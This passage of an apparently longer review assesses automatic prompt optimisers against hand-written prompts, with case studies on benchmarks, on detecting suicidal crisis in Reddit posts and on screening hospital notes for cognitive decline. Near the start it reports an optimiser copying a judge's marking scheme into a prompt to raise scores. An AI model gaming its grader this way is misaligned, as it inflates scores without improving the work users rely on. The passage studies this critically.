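They do not explain the 0.047 drop in score between the two measurements, which is nearly seven times their noise figure. Even the lower score is far above the hand-written prompt's 0.697, although they measured that in a separate comparison, where the basic prompt scored 0.686. This is the clearest case here of an optimiser beating a hand-written prompt on a strong model.

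A quarter of the 0.14 came from a section of style rules. The rules required an exact two-template format for the summary and particular names for the metrics, and included a warning that violations would lead to a failing score. The reflector had derived these rules from feedback that broke each score into its components, so it had in effect reconstructed part of the judge's marking scheme and copied it into the prompt.

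Yang and Li describe this as gaming the judge, but whether it is depends on how the summary is used. If another program requires the metrics under those names, the rules are a requirement missing from the basic prompt, and a competent engineer would have added them. If the rules affect only the judge's score, they raised it without improving the analysis. The score is the same in both cases, so someone who knows what the summary is for has to read the prompt and decide.

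The remaining 0.105 came from clearer instructions about the order of calculations and the meaning of accounting terms. Without the style rules, accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.62, and with them it reached 0.69. The scores fit a marking scheme that weights accuracy and format about equally, which would mean the format was nearly perfect from the start. If so, most of the gain fits none of the three kinds of headroom very well. The model presumably knew enough accounting, had room to answer and followed the format, but nobody had told it which conventions applied. An accountant could have put those in the prompt, and GEPA inferred them from marked examples.

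This result comes from one search on one task with 20 test examples, and the gain of 0.035 is less than a single example can add to the score. Under the same procedure, GEPA produced no gain on qwen3.8-flash, and ESPO produced none on gpt-6. Yang and Li suggest that the gain required both free rewriting of the text and a particular model.

### Unfinished answers in mathematics

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, used larger test sets and checked how individual answers changed. They ran two reasoning models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, on their own computers, testing them on 250 competition maths problems from MATH-500 and 500 questions from HotpotQA, this time with the relevant articles supplied among irrelevant ones.

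The comparison included a one-line prompt, a hand-written prompt, GEPA and SkillOpt. SkillOpt leaves the prompt unchanged and writes a separate document of advice for the model, accepting an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. Claude Opus 4.8 was the reflector for both optimisers. The mathematics scores are percentages of correct answers, and the HotpotQA scores measure word overlap between each answer and the expected one.

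| | MATH-500, DeepSeek | MATH-500, Qwen | HotpotQA, DeepSeek | HotpotQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt | 85.2 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| Hand-written prompt | 87.2 | 86.8 | 79.4 | 79.7 |
| GEPA | 90.8 | 90.4 | 80.9 | 82.2 |
| SkillOpt | 85.6 | 86.4 | 75.3 | 78.9 |

In mathematics, GEPA scored 3.6 points higher than the hand-written prompt on both models, a difference of nine problems out of 250. Its gains over the one-line prompt were statistically significant, at 5.6 points on DeepSeek and 7.6 on Qwen. The hand-written prompt's gains over the one-line prompt were 2.0 points on DeepSeek, which was not significant, and 4.0 on Qwen, which was borderline.

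The DeepSeek gain came mainly from more answers being finished and put in an accepted format, rather than from better mathematics. With GEPA's prompt, 18 answers previously marked wrong were marked right, and 4 went the other way. In 12 of the 18, the model had used up its limit of 4,096 tokens under the one-line prompt without giving an answer. GEPA's prompt told it to output only the final answer in a box, and the average output fell from 1,104 tokens to 727. In the other 6, the model had given the right value in a form the scoring program rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. Giummarra and colleagues found no case in which GEPA's prompt had corrected demonstrably wrong reasoning. They traced the causes in less detail on Qwen, but the prompt there also added many rules about answer format.

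These 12 repaired answers qualify Yang and Li's claim that a prompt can't help with cut-off output. No wording will fit a long calculation into 150 tokens, but with a limit of 4,096, a model may be able to finish if it leaves out the explanation. Raising the limit might have had much the same effect without any optimisation.

On HotpotQA, nothing beat the one-line prompt. GEPA returned it unchanged for Qwen, and the hand-written prompt lowered the score by more than two points on both models. SkillOpt did worst. The edit it accepted for DeepSeek encouraged fuller answers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the expected answer was "8,211". Many users would accept the longer answer, so part of the loss may be due to the scoring method.

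The hand-written prompt could have been stronger. It followed standard practice and nobody revised it, while the optimisers could learn from 150 training examples. In a pilot on HotpotQA, Giummarra and colleagues started the optimisers from a hand-tuned prompt. GEPA ran for almost ten hours and returned that prompt unchanged, and SkillOpt rejected all 20 edits it proposed. The researchers then switched to one-line seed prompts so that the optimisers would have something to improve.

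### Optimised prompts that did worse

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026), a study of combining several search techniques in one optimiser, reports GEPA's worst result. The task model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the main task was a set of hard multi-step arithmetic problems, with 30 training examples and 50 test examples. A plain instruction scored 62.4%, and a fixed hand-written prompt designed for mathematics scored 70.0%. GEPA's prompts averaged 34.0% over five runs, and those from Singh's own optimiser averaged 46.4%.

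Singh attributes the fall to overfitting. With 30 examples, a cluster of similar failures can dominate the reflector's input and push the prompt towards a narrow strategy that fails elsewhere. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because Singh used a reimplementation of GEPA instead of the original program, and because the unoptimised prompt scored only about 33% on the training examples, against 62.4% on the test examples. Overfitting can't explain that gap, since the unoptimised prompt hadn't been fitted to any examples. The training problems may have been harder, or the two measurements may have differed in some other way.

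On a set of logic puzzles, however, GEPA's average of 79.2% equalled the unoptimised score, also with 30 training examples. Singh's results support a safer conclusion about the fixed prompts, which needed no training data. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the arithmetic score to 68.0%. In a separate test, a program with built-in step-by-step reasoning scored 71.1% before MIPROv2 optimised it and 68.9% afterwards. Recent models reason without being asked, so this instruction helps them less.

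Large gains are still possible on strong models when the task is unfamiliar. In *Simplicity is Enough*, Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on five business tasks that required software tools. The researchers all work for UiPath, which sells such systems. With GPT-5 also acting as reflector, GEPA raised the score for looking up insurance claims from 57.3 to 90.3 and for scheduling meetings from 44.0 to 70.0. It lowered the score on product questions from 83.7 to 73.3, and on customer support it kept the original prompt. GEPA used the same examples for training and validation in these runs, which may have hidden the loss on product questions until the test.

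*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a gain for GEPA with GPT-5, from 35.6% to 42.2% on a set of command-line tasks. Neither paper included a separately hand-tuned prompt, so it is hard to say how much of these gains an engineer would have achieved in a few days.

Dumitrescu and colleagues also tested how much information about failures a GPT-5 optimiser needs. They built their own optimiser, ReAPO, in which a single agent runs the prompt, studies the failures and edits the text. On the public benchmarks they tried, hiding the details of the failures lowered its score by at most 3.4 points. On meeting scheduling, the original prompt scored 51.4. ReAPO's prompt scored 36.1 when the agent was given only overall scores, and 71.1 when it could read the failures. A strong model may already have information about what a well-known benchmark requires, but a company's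 procedures have to be supplied to it. Hospital procedures are probably more like a company's, so Zhou and Cheng's finding that the reflector gained little from reading errors may not apply to them.

*Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six optimisers on four tasks, three times each, with a Claude Haiku model. The six included APE and OPRO but not GEPA. Of the 72 runs, 49% scored below the unoptimised prompt. On one task, all six methods improved the score, by up to 6.8 points. If none of the failures came from that task, about two-thirds of the runs on the other three tasks scored below the unoptimised prompt.

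The successful task differed from the others in having an output format that the model could produce but did not use by default. Giummarra and colleagues' boxed answers fit this description well. Part of GEPA's gain on gpt-6 fits it too, though the accounting conventions involve more than format.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the starting prompt. Two papers tested GEPA with GPT-4.1 mini on HotpotQA. Agrawal and colleagues reported that it raised the score from 38.0 to 69.0, while Li and colleagues reported a rise from 63.0 to 65.8. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the final scores were close, and the 25-point gap between the starting scores accounts for most of the difference in the gains.

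The choice of edits matters too. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied thousands of successive prompt revisions by DSPy, TextGrad and GEPA. Their main analysis compared revisions that increased a given prompt feature with revisions that did not. On tasks that involve a sequence of operations, changes in accuracy were about 6 points worse when a revision added redundant or irrelevant material, and about 6 points better when it told the model to monitor its own reasoning. Only these two of 60 associations survived a correction for the number of tests, and the analysis can't show that the edits caused the changes. In mathematics, the average starting accuracy was already 97%, so an edit could lower accuracy much more than it could raise it.

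Another source of disagreement is luck in choosing the winner. Suppose an optimiser tries k prompts that are no better than the seed and scores each on n validation examples. Let σ be the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference between a candidate's score and the seed's. Giummarra and colleagues estimate that the best candidate will appear to beat the seed by about

(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k).

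SkillOpt tried 20 edits on 50 mathematics problems with DeepSeek, and σ was 0.24. For these values, the formula gives an expected gain of 8.3 points from luck alone. SkillOpt's apparent gain was only 6.0 points, of which 0.4 remained on the test set. GEPA evaluated three prompts on 100 problems, for which the formula gives 3.4 points. Its apparent gain was also 6.0 points, and it held up in testing.

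The formula is only a rough guide. On HotpotQA with Qwen, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on its selection set, which looks far too large to be luck, but lost 3.2 points on the test set.

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) found even wider gaps. Chen replaced GEPA's reflection and evolution with APE's simpler method of generating prompts from examples and keeping the best. With GPT-4.1 mini, this method matched GEPA's average of 61.1 over six benchmarks using fewer than half as many rollouts. GEPA still scored higher on HotpotQA and on one of the two mathematics benchmarks.

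The tie slightly overstates how well the simple method did. On HoVer, the fact-checking task, Chen first ran a small search, which did poorly, and then reported a much larger one. With the small search, the average would have been 1.5 points lower. Each result also comes from a single run. Still, the tie is consistent with Zhou and Cheng's evidence that testing candidates is important.

In Chen's experiments, the winning prompt for IFBench scored 96.7 in validation and 51.5 on the test set. Chen attributes the gap to small validation sets on which scores were already near the maximum, but part of it must also come from the unfamiliar requirements in IFBench's test set. LiveBench-Math gives clearer evidence that validation scores can mislead, because a longer search there raised the validation score and lowered the test score.

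Finally, results change from one run to the next, sometimes for reasons unrelated to the prompt. On AIME, a small set of competition problems, Dumitrescu and colleagues ran the unoptimised prompt five times and got an average of 47.3 (95% confidence interval 42.0 to 52.7). Many published gains are smaller than that interval. Giummarra and colleagues repeated their whole procedure on Qwen, and GEPA's gain in mathematics was 4.8 points the first time and 7.6 the second. In the first attempt, SkillOpt had finished ahead of GEPA. That attempt also had many more failed requests, which counted as wrong answers.

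Scores can also vary because of the commercial services that run the models. Yang and Li ran an identical prompt on GPQA twice, 48 hours apart, and the score fell from 0.873 to 0.650. The original behaviour later returned, and they concluded that the provider had temporarily changed how it ran the model. Anyone who had tested an old prompt in the first run and a new one in the second could have wrongly attributed a change of more than 20 points to the prompt. Yang and Li also found that a service selling access to several models had sent some of their gpt-6 requests to a different model during outages without telling them, and they discarded those results.

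### A test before adopting an optimised prompt

Before starting a search, a team can check whether optimisation is likely to improve the prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend generating 10 to 20 candidate prompts, which takes about ten minutes and costs about $5. If the best candidate scores less than 2 points above the unoptimised prompt, they advise keeping the unoptimised one.

This check is better at ruling optimisation out than at justifying it. With 20 candidates and σ at 0.24, reducing the expected gain from luck to 2 points would take about 860 examples. A flat result is more informative, because no candidate came out ahead even with the help of chance. It is not conclusive, though, since GEPA's gain on gpt-6 came from learning conventions from marked answers, and a quick batch of rewordings might have missed those conventions.

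If the check looks promising, the studies above suggest this procedure:

1. Ask a domain expert and a prompt engineer to write a prompt together, with the criteria and the exact output format, and let them revise it using the same training examples that the optimiser will get.
2. Sort the remaining failures by cause. Correct the output limit and any over-strict scoring first. If the model lacks knowledge, try a better model or give it reference material.
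3. Run the optimiser several times from the hand-written prompt and choose one candidate by its validation score.
4. Have the domain expert read that candidate and remove anything that serves only the judge.
5. Test the basic, hand-written and optimised prompts on examples that nobody has used before. Alternate between the prompts on the same day, repeat each one several times, and record which model answered.
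6. Count the answers that the optimised prompt repairs and breaks relative to the hand-written one, and keep the hand-written prompt unless the difference is clear.

Published comparisons tend to skip the first step. Singh's fixed prompts and Giummarra and colleagues' hand-written prompt were written without the training examples, so their results compare a person who has not seen the data with a program that has.

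Yang and Li automated a rule like the last step. Their program picks the prompt with the highest validation score, but prefers the simpler of two prompts when the difference between their scores is within the noise, and it rejects an optimised prompt that does worse than the original. It caught both of the collapsed searches in its first seven trials. Over 77 comparisons, however, always picking the prompt with the highest validation score worked better, mainly because the program chose the basic prompt too often in creative writing. Safety-critical pipelines have another reason to prefer simpler prompts, because a domain expert can check a short prompt more thoroughly than a long one.

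With fewer test examples, a new prompt needs a larger improvement to reach statistical significance. If two prompts are equally good, each answer that changes between right and wrong is as likely to be a repair as a break. A split at least as uneven as Giummarra and colleagues' 18 repairs and 4 breaks would then occur by chance, in either direction, about once in 200 tests. With 20 test examples, each marked right or wrong, the smallest improvement that would reach the usual 5% threshold is six repairs and no breaks, or 30 percentage points.

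Rare, serious errors need a separate count. A prompt that catches all 60 true cases in a test set could still miss up to about 5% of such cases in use, based on a 95% confidence interval. Lowering that limit to 1% would require a test set of about 300 true cases, all labelled by someone qualified, and the prompt would have to catch every one.

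## Detecting suicidal crisis in online posts

In most of the comparisons so far, nobody had spent long on the hand-written prompt. Schulhoff and colleagues describe a case in which an expert prompt engineer spent about 20 hours working on one to find signs of suicidal crisis in Reddit posts. An automatic optimiser then searched for a prompt using the same labelled posts, and its prompt did better than the expert's. The case dates from 2024 and used versions of GPT-4, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. It is still useful as a detailed record of how a skilled prompt engineer misunderstood a clinical task.

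### What the engineer had to work with

Suicide Crisis Syndrome is a state of acute distress in which a person is at high risk of imminent suicidal behaviour. Its most important predictive factor is entrapment, a desire to escape an unbearable situation and a belief that every way out is blocked. Assessing the syndrome normally takes a clinical interview or a questionnaire with dozens of questions. A program that recognised entrapment in ordinary writing could help clinicians notice people they would otherwise miss.

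The data were 221 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a peer-support forum for people struggling with suicidal thoughts. Two coders trained to recognise the syndrome labelled each post for entrapment. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The engineer, also the paper's lead author, received 121 of the labelled posts, and the other 100 were the test set.

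The engineer also received a short summary of the syndrome and a list of ten phrases, such as "feeling doomed" and "feeling like there is no exit", but had no other information about the syndrome. The coders had used the list as a rough first guide, but they already knew the syndrome and knew that the list was neither complete nor a formal definition.

The labels record how experts read the posts. Schulhoff (2025) made clear in a conference talk, *Prompt Engineering & AI Red Teaming*, that nobody had data on what the writers later did. Even a perfect score would therefore show that the model labels posts as the experts do, not that it can predict suicide attempts.

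### Twenty hours of prompt engineering

At first the model did not label the posts. It replied as if the writer were asking for help and recommended a crisis line. The engineer eventually switched to another version, GPT-4-32K, which gave one-word answers.

Most of the 47 recorded steps went into trying different techniques. The table gives the main results on the development posts. The F2 scores, which give misses more weight than false alarms, are calculated from the published precision and sensitivity.

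| Prompt | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of phrases only | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| List and ten labelled posts | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| List, email, "explicit" rule, one explained post | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| The same without the email | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| List, email twice, "explicit" rule | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| The same with ten explained posts (best F1) | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
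| The same with twenty explained posts | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Best prompt, email only once | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Best prompt, names in the email changed | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Best prompt, no email | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The step-by-step results show that the best prompt had a precision of 0.38 and a sensitivity of 0.86, though one passage in the paper swaps the two figures.

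The "explained posts" came from a technique the engineer devised, Automatic Directed Chain-of-Thought. The model labelled a post, and the engineer asked it why. If the label was wrong, the engineer told the model the right one and asked it to explain that instead. The post, the explanation and the right label then went into the prompt as a worked example. A reflector does something similar, but here a person ran the loop.

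In the email, the engineer's professor had explained the aims of the project. Removing the email from the first prompt that included it halved that prompt's F1 score. Schulhoff and colleagues think the email helped because it gave background on the purpose of the labels. If so, some of the prompt's performance came from knowledge of the project, which skill with wording could not have supplied.

The second copy of the email was a pasting mistake. Removing it lowered the best F1 score from 0.53 to 0.45, and so did replacing the names in the email with random ones. Schulhoff and colleagues treat this as evidence that prompting is a "black art", but chance could explain much of it. The first prompt found every true case, but only a quarter of the posts it flagged were true cases, so the 121 posts contained at most about 30. The fall in sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.74 is therefore at most about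 four posts. Rerunning an unchanged prompt could also change F1 by 0.04. The engineer had picked this prompt out of dozens because it scored highest, so luck had probably raised its score a little, and almost any change would probably have lowered it.

Another problem was that, with the twenty explained posts, the program could find no label in about 11% of the model's answers. The engineer wrote a second prompt to extract the missing labels. This improved accuracy but not F1, because many of those answers turned out to be wrong. Leaving them out had made the earlier scores look better than they should have. When a deployed system can't classify a post, the safest choice is to send it to a person.

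By the engineer's own account in the 2025 talk, the gains stopped after about ten hours.

### The optimiser's result

The optimiser came from DSPy and used the same development posts and the list of phrases, with F1 as its metric. It worked by choosing examples. Optimisers of this type add both plain labelled examples and the program's own successful runs, according to the DSPy documentation page *BootstrapFewShot family*. This one tried different random selections over 16 rounds. It never read failures, wrote criticism or reworded instructions, so the result is evidence for automatic search but not for self-reflection.

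DSPy's best prompt contained 15 labelled posts without explanations and one with reasoning that the model had generated. It used neither the professor's email nor the rule about explicit statements. On the 100 test posts, its precision was 0.385, its sensitivity 0.952 and its F1 0.548. The engineer's F1 of 0.53 was measured on the posts used to develop the prompt, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Schulhoff and colleagues also tested the engineer's prompts with ten and twenty explained examples on the test set. They show those scores in a bar chart and describe DSPy's best prompt as performing "much better".

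With 100 test posts, only one set of whole numbers fits DSPy's scores:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrapment | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| No entrapment | 32 | 47 | 79 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The prompt missed one of the 21 positive cases. A second miss would have lowered sensitivity from 95% to 90% and F1 from 0.548 to 0.528. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 76% to nearly 100%, so the same prompt could miss almost a quarter of positive cases in use.

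It also flagged more than half of all the posts. That might be acceptable on a forum for people in crisis, where moderators could set the rest aside. On a general forum where 2% of posts expressed entrapment, the same error rates would produce about 21 false alarms for every true case.

DSPy's search used gpt-4-0125-preview, while the engineer had developed the manual prompts on GPT-4-32K. Part of DSPy's advantage may therefore come from the difference in models, or from running a prompt on a model it was not written for, rather than from a better prompt.

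In an interview with the podcast Latent Space, the engineer said that DSPy had outperformed 20 hours of manual prompt engineering in ten minutes. The ten minutes cover only the search. Before it began, the coders had labelled the posts, and other people had defined entrapment and set aside the posts for testing. The engineer acknowledged in that interview and in The Cognitive Revolution's *Delving into The Prompt Report, with Sander Schulhoff of LearnPrompting.org* that an optimiser of this kind needs examples with known right answers.

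### The rule about explicit statements

The first prompts flagged far too many posts. To find out why, the engineer examined the twelfth post, which the model had flagged and the coders had not. The writer had lost income after a demotion, was about to be evicted and expected to become homeless. The model's explanation also mentioned hopelessness and a plan for suicide.

The engineer objected that the writer never said they felt trapped, and tried several stronger instructions, one of them entirely in capitals. The model kept flagging the post. The engineer then added a rule, marked as important, that a post counts only if the writer explicitly says they feel trapped. The rule stayed in the prompt until the end.

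The rule was clinically wrong, because people often express entrapment indirectly, as experts who had read the posts knew. It also pushed the model towards missing cases, which is probably the worse error in this task. Schulhoff and colleagues say that this insight came only later, and they mainly recommend that prompt engineers and domain experts stay in regular contact.

The engineer had made up a rule to explain the label on one post, but there were other possible explanations. A person can be suicidal without feeling trapped in the clinical sense, or the coders may have made a mistake, since hopelessness was on their own list. One of the coders could probably have settled the question in a few minutes.

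The error then spread to the worked examples in the best prompt. When the engineer asked the model to explain why other posts were negative, it sometimes answered that the writer had not explicitly expressed feeling trapped, and those explanations became worked examples. The model was repeating the rule from its prompt, although its explanations looked like independent support for that rule.

### Whether an optimiser would have caught the mistake

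The labels contained evidence against the rule. When the engineer introduced it, sensitivity fell from 0.91 to 0.33 and F1 from 0.45 to 0.36. An optimiser that kept only prompts with a higher F1 would have rejected this one, but the engineer kept the idea because it seemed promising.

However, the engineer had also removed the ten labelled posts at that step and added the twelfth post as an example of what to reject. A later prompt with the rule but no examples had a sensitivity of 0.92. The rule seems to have had little effect without an example showing how to apply it. That later prompt's F1 was 0.44, higher than the 0.40 for the list alone, so an optimiser comparing the two prompts would have accepted the rule even though it is clinically false.

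A reflective optimiser might have written the rule "count only explicit statements" itself. The first prompt missed no true cases, so the optimiser would have had only false alarms to learn from. A natural response to false alarms is to make the prompt stricter, as this rule does. The optimiser would have seen missed cases only after a stricter prompt had produced some. Whether it then corrected the rule would depend on how many indirect expressions of entrapment the training and validation sets contained.

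DSPy's search avoided this error because it could not write rules. Its 15 labelled posts conveyed the coders' judgement without anyone having to describe it. However, a clinician would find it much harder to tell what a model will infer from 15 posts than to read a rule and object to it. The prompt also contains real messages from people in distress, which raises the same privacy problem as the name in GEPA's PUPA prompt.

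The ranking of the prompts also depends on the metric. The prompt with ten explained posts scores higher than the one with twenty on F1, the two score equally on F2, and a heavier penalty for misses would favour the one with twenty. If the coders had followed the same wrong rule, no optimiser could have discovered the mistake, because the labels would have matched it.

### Did human revision help?

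Schulhoff and colleagues conclude that combining automation with human revision worked best. In the 2025 talk, Schulhoff ranked the manual prompts lowest on F1, DSPy's prompt higher, and DSPy's prompt with small edits by a colleague highest.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for the last step is thin, since it rests on one edited prompt and a test set with 21 true cases. One extra miss changes F1 by 0.02, and repeat runs of one prompt on the development posts differed by up to 0.04. The edit would need to have improved the result by several posts to be distinguishable from chance, and even then one success would not show that human edits usually help.

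The edits were also a little extra prompt engineering, and the case study includes no prompt that a clinician had corrected. An informative test would have been to have a clinician remove the rule from the engineer's best prompt and fix the explanations that relied on it, then compare the result with DSPy's prompt on the same model. Without that test, the support for involving domain experts comes from the account of the mistake rather than from the scores.

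### Prompts built from clinical criteria

For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), another study of suicide risk, a licensed clinician wrote the prompt given to every model and included clinical criteria from the start. The prompt defines four levels of risk for social media posts and covers cases that are easily confused. For example, hopelessness or a wish to die without a plan belongs on the second level, while concern about a suicidal friend belongs on the lowest. The engineer had to guess boundaries like these from labels.

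*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* prompted GPT-4o mini with a condensed version of its human coders' manual and eight labelled examples. In early trials without the examples, the model had trouble telling suicidal language from signs of depression or anxiety. Even a prompt based on the coders' manual needed examples to make this distinction, which fits DSPy's success with labelled posts.

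### Testing an expert's prompt part by part

*clickBrick prompt engineering* (Verhees, Huth and colleagues, 2026) tested how much each part of an expert-written prompt contributes, using admission notes from a German psychiatric hospital and 12 yes-or-no tasks, including suicidality, depression, mania and disturbed sleep. Each prompt began with a plain question, such as whether the patient shows symptoms of depression. The researchers then added "bricks": a professional role, a short clinical definition, labelled examples, and a request to reason step by step. They ran two open models on the hospital's own computers: GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before it answers, and the older Llama 3.1 70B.

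Three raters, two of them psychiatrists, labelled 100 cases. The metric was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. When true cases are rare, one miss lowers the score more than one false alarm does, but how much more depends on prevalence rather than on a judgement of how harmful each error is.

For Llama, average balanced accuracy rose from 56.2% with the worst prompts to 82.8% with the best. That gap overstates what the bricks achieved, because in 5 of the 12 tasks the worst prompt was one the researchers had deliberately filled with typing errors. The plain questions already averaged 76.4%, so the best prompts gained about 6 points over them, and nearly a third of that gain came from the sleep task. With GPT-OSS-120B, the best prompt beat the plain question only on depression. Yang and Li likewise found that better prompts helped a reasoning model little on most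 tasks.

For suicidality, the plain question performed best. The raters also agreed relatively well on it (Fleiss' kappa 0.73). Perhaps the notes usually state suicidality clearly enough that neither a doctor nor a model needs much guidance. For self-endangerment, the raters' kappa was only 0.18. Across the 12 tasks, the models tended to do better where the raters agreed more. An optimiser working on self-endangerment would be fitting its prompt to labels that the raters themselves could not reproduce, so it would make more sense for them to settle the definition first.

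Verhees and colleagues did not try an automated optimiser. They encourage others to do so, but warn that it could overfit the labelled cases. They also argue that expert-led design is easier to explain and does not require anyone to validate the prompt's contents afterwards. Their own results weaken this argument, because some additions they had expected to help, including labelled examples and a more elaborate reasoning prompt, made performance worse on some tasks. Experts can judge whether a definition is clinically correct, but they still need to test how it affects the model's output.

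Overfitting is also a risk in clickBrick, because the researchers chose the best prompt for each task on the same 100 cases they used to score it. The reported gains therefore include some luck. The researchers also used each model's output on 2,520 admissions to predict the diagnosis at discharge. With Llama, balanced accuracy was 76.2% for the best prompts and 71.9% for the worst. This confirms that bad prompts lose clinically useful information, but the comparison left out the plain questions, so it does not show that the best prompts are better than those.

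## Screening hospital notes for cognitive decline

A team at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, used older patients' notes to compare a prompt written with a neurologist's guidance against one written by a program that critiqued its own errors. Verhees and colleagues had left this comparison to others. The results, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in January 2026, showed that the program's prompt did better on the patients used to develop it but worse on new patients, where it missed nearly four in ten of those whom clinicians had marked as cases.

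The prompts were meant to detect "cognitive concerns", signs of trouble with memory, attention, language or reasoning. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), the research group's own account, points out that standard memory tests need trained staff and an in-person visit. Timing matters because drugs such as lecanemab work best early in Alzheimer's disease. Hospital notes already contain hints of decline, such as a relative's worry mentioned in passing, and a program that picked up these hints could get patients tested sooner.

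### Two ways to write the prompt

The data were about 3,300 notes from 200 patients. According to Live Science's *Can AI detect cognitive decline better than a doctor?*, the notes covered three years of clinic visits, progress notes and discharge summaries. Clinicians had already reviewed the charts and recorded whether each patient had a cognitive concern, and the team used these labels as the correct answers. Half of the patients in the refinement set had a concern, compared with a third in the validation set. The team used its "validation" set as a test set, to measure how well finished prompts performed.

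The prompts and raw counts appear in an earlier preprint of the study, *An Agentic AI Workflow for Detecting Cognitive Concerns in Real-world Data* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which apparently covers the same patients. The preprint used an older Llama model and reported different scores, but its outline of the two methods matches the later accounts. Both methods began with a one-line yes-or-no question asking whether the note indicated any cognitive concern.

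In the expert-driven method, a neurologist read a random selection of the missed cases and false alarms and explained what had gone wrong. The team revised the prompt and ran it again. HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026) reports that they did this with three language models for the published study.

The automated method used five "agents". Each is the same small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with its own standing instructions. A round goes like this:

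1. The specialist reads the notes under the current prompt and answers yes or no, with a reason.
2. The program compares the answers with the clinicians' labels and calculates sensitivity and specificity.
3. If sensitivity is too low, the sensitivity improver studies the missed cases and looks for evidence that the specialist overlooked. If specificity is too low, the specificity improver studies the false alarms.
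4. A summariser (there is one for each improver) merges the suggestions into a new prompt.

The loop ends when both measures reach their targets or when further rounds bring little change. In the preprint, both targets were 0.8, the loop also stopped if sensitivity changed by less than 0.1, and it ran for at most three rounds. In the terms used for GEPA, the specialist is the task model and the other four agents together are the reflector. The agents work on one prompt at a time instead of keeping a pool of prompts.

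The sensitivity improver's task was harder because the labels applied to patients, not to notes, and patients in the refinement set had an average of 22 notes each. When the specialist missed a patient, the label didn't show which note contained the evidence. Tian and colleagues tried summarising the notes of missed patients, but this did not raise sensitivity.

### What each method wrote

In the preprint, the neurologist mainly contributed a definition of cognitive decline and an instruction not to treat risk factors or normal test results as evidence of it. The definition listed the mental abilities that can decline and required the decline to go beyond normal ageing. One intermediate revision also asked whether the concern was current or only possible, and the model then flagged every patient it could classify. ChatGPT-4o produced the final wording after the team described the remaining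 problem to it. So even the "expert-driven" prompt was partly a model's work, although the neurologist diagnosed the errors.

The agents' final prompt was a checklist that told the model to answer yes if a note mentioned any item, including dementia drugs, diagnoses, memory tests and reported changes in thinking. Much of this is sensible, but the list also includes "preserved independence in functional abilities" and the absence of delirium or major psychiatric illness. Taken literally, these items would flag a healthy, independent patient as having cognitive decline. Doctors check similar conditions to distinguish mild impairment from dementia or delirium, so the agents may have copied the items from a clinical guideline without preserving their meaning. The checklist also counts any mention of a memory test, whatever the result, a mistake the neurologist had specifically excluded.

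This prompt nevertheless had a specificity of 1.00, so the model evidently did not apply it literally. A neurologist reading it would have quickly struck out those lines, but the scores did not reveal the problem. A model that followed the prompt more faithfully might flag almost everyone.

### The agents' lead and its reversal

On the refinement patients in the published study, the agents' prompt reached an F1 of 0.93 and the expert-driven prompt 0.87. On the validation patients, the agents' sensitivity fell from 0.91 to 0.62, with a specificity of 0.98. Those two figures and the prevalence of 33% are enough to work out F1. Among 1,000 such patients, 330 have a concern. The prompt finds 205 of them and misses 125, and it wrongly flags 13 of the other 670, so

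F1 = (2 × 205) / (2 × 205 + 13 + 125) = 0.75.

The agents reached "over 90% of expert-level accuracy", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study*. If that ratio refers to F1, the expert-driven prompt scored roughly 0.8. The preprint shows a smaller version of the same reversal, with the agents ahead 0.91 to 0.90 on refinement data and behind 0.76 to 0.79 on validation data.

The preprint's lead on refinement data also depends on which patients it counted. When the model gave an unusable answer, Tian and colleagues labelled the patient "uncertain" and left that patient out. The agents' prompt produced 33 uncertain patients out of 100, and 27 of them were among the 50 people without a concern. Its perfect specificity therefore describes only 23 people. In its guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, advises against discarding unclear results. One option it offers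 is to calculate the scores twice, treating the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. For the preprint's refinement data, that gives:

| F1 on refinement patients | Agents' prompt | Expert-driven prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain patients left out | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Uncertain patients counted as flagged | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Uncertain patients counted as not flagged | 0.85 | 0.87 |

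The expert-driven prompt does better both times. The gap between the methods is larger in the published study, so its result may not depend on exclusions in this way, but that possibility is a reason to check how many patients each of its scores covers.

### The same prompt at 5% prevalence

CLAI describes the validation set as having real-world prevalence. A third is high for a general population, even an elderly one. Gianattasio, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2024), in *Case Definition for Diagnosed Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias in Medicare*, found evidence of likely or highly likely dementia in 9.1% of people covered by Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Cognitive concerns are broader than dementia, so their prevalence would be higher than that, but a hospital that screened all its adult patients could easily have a rate of 5%. With the same sensitivity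 and specificity, 1,000 patients would divide as follows:

| | 33% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
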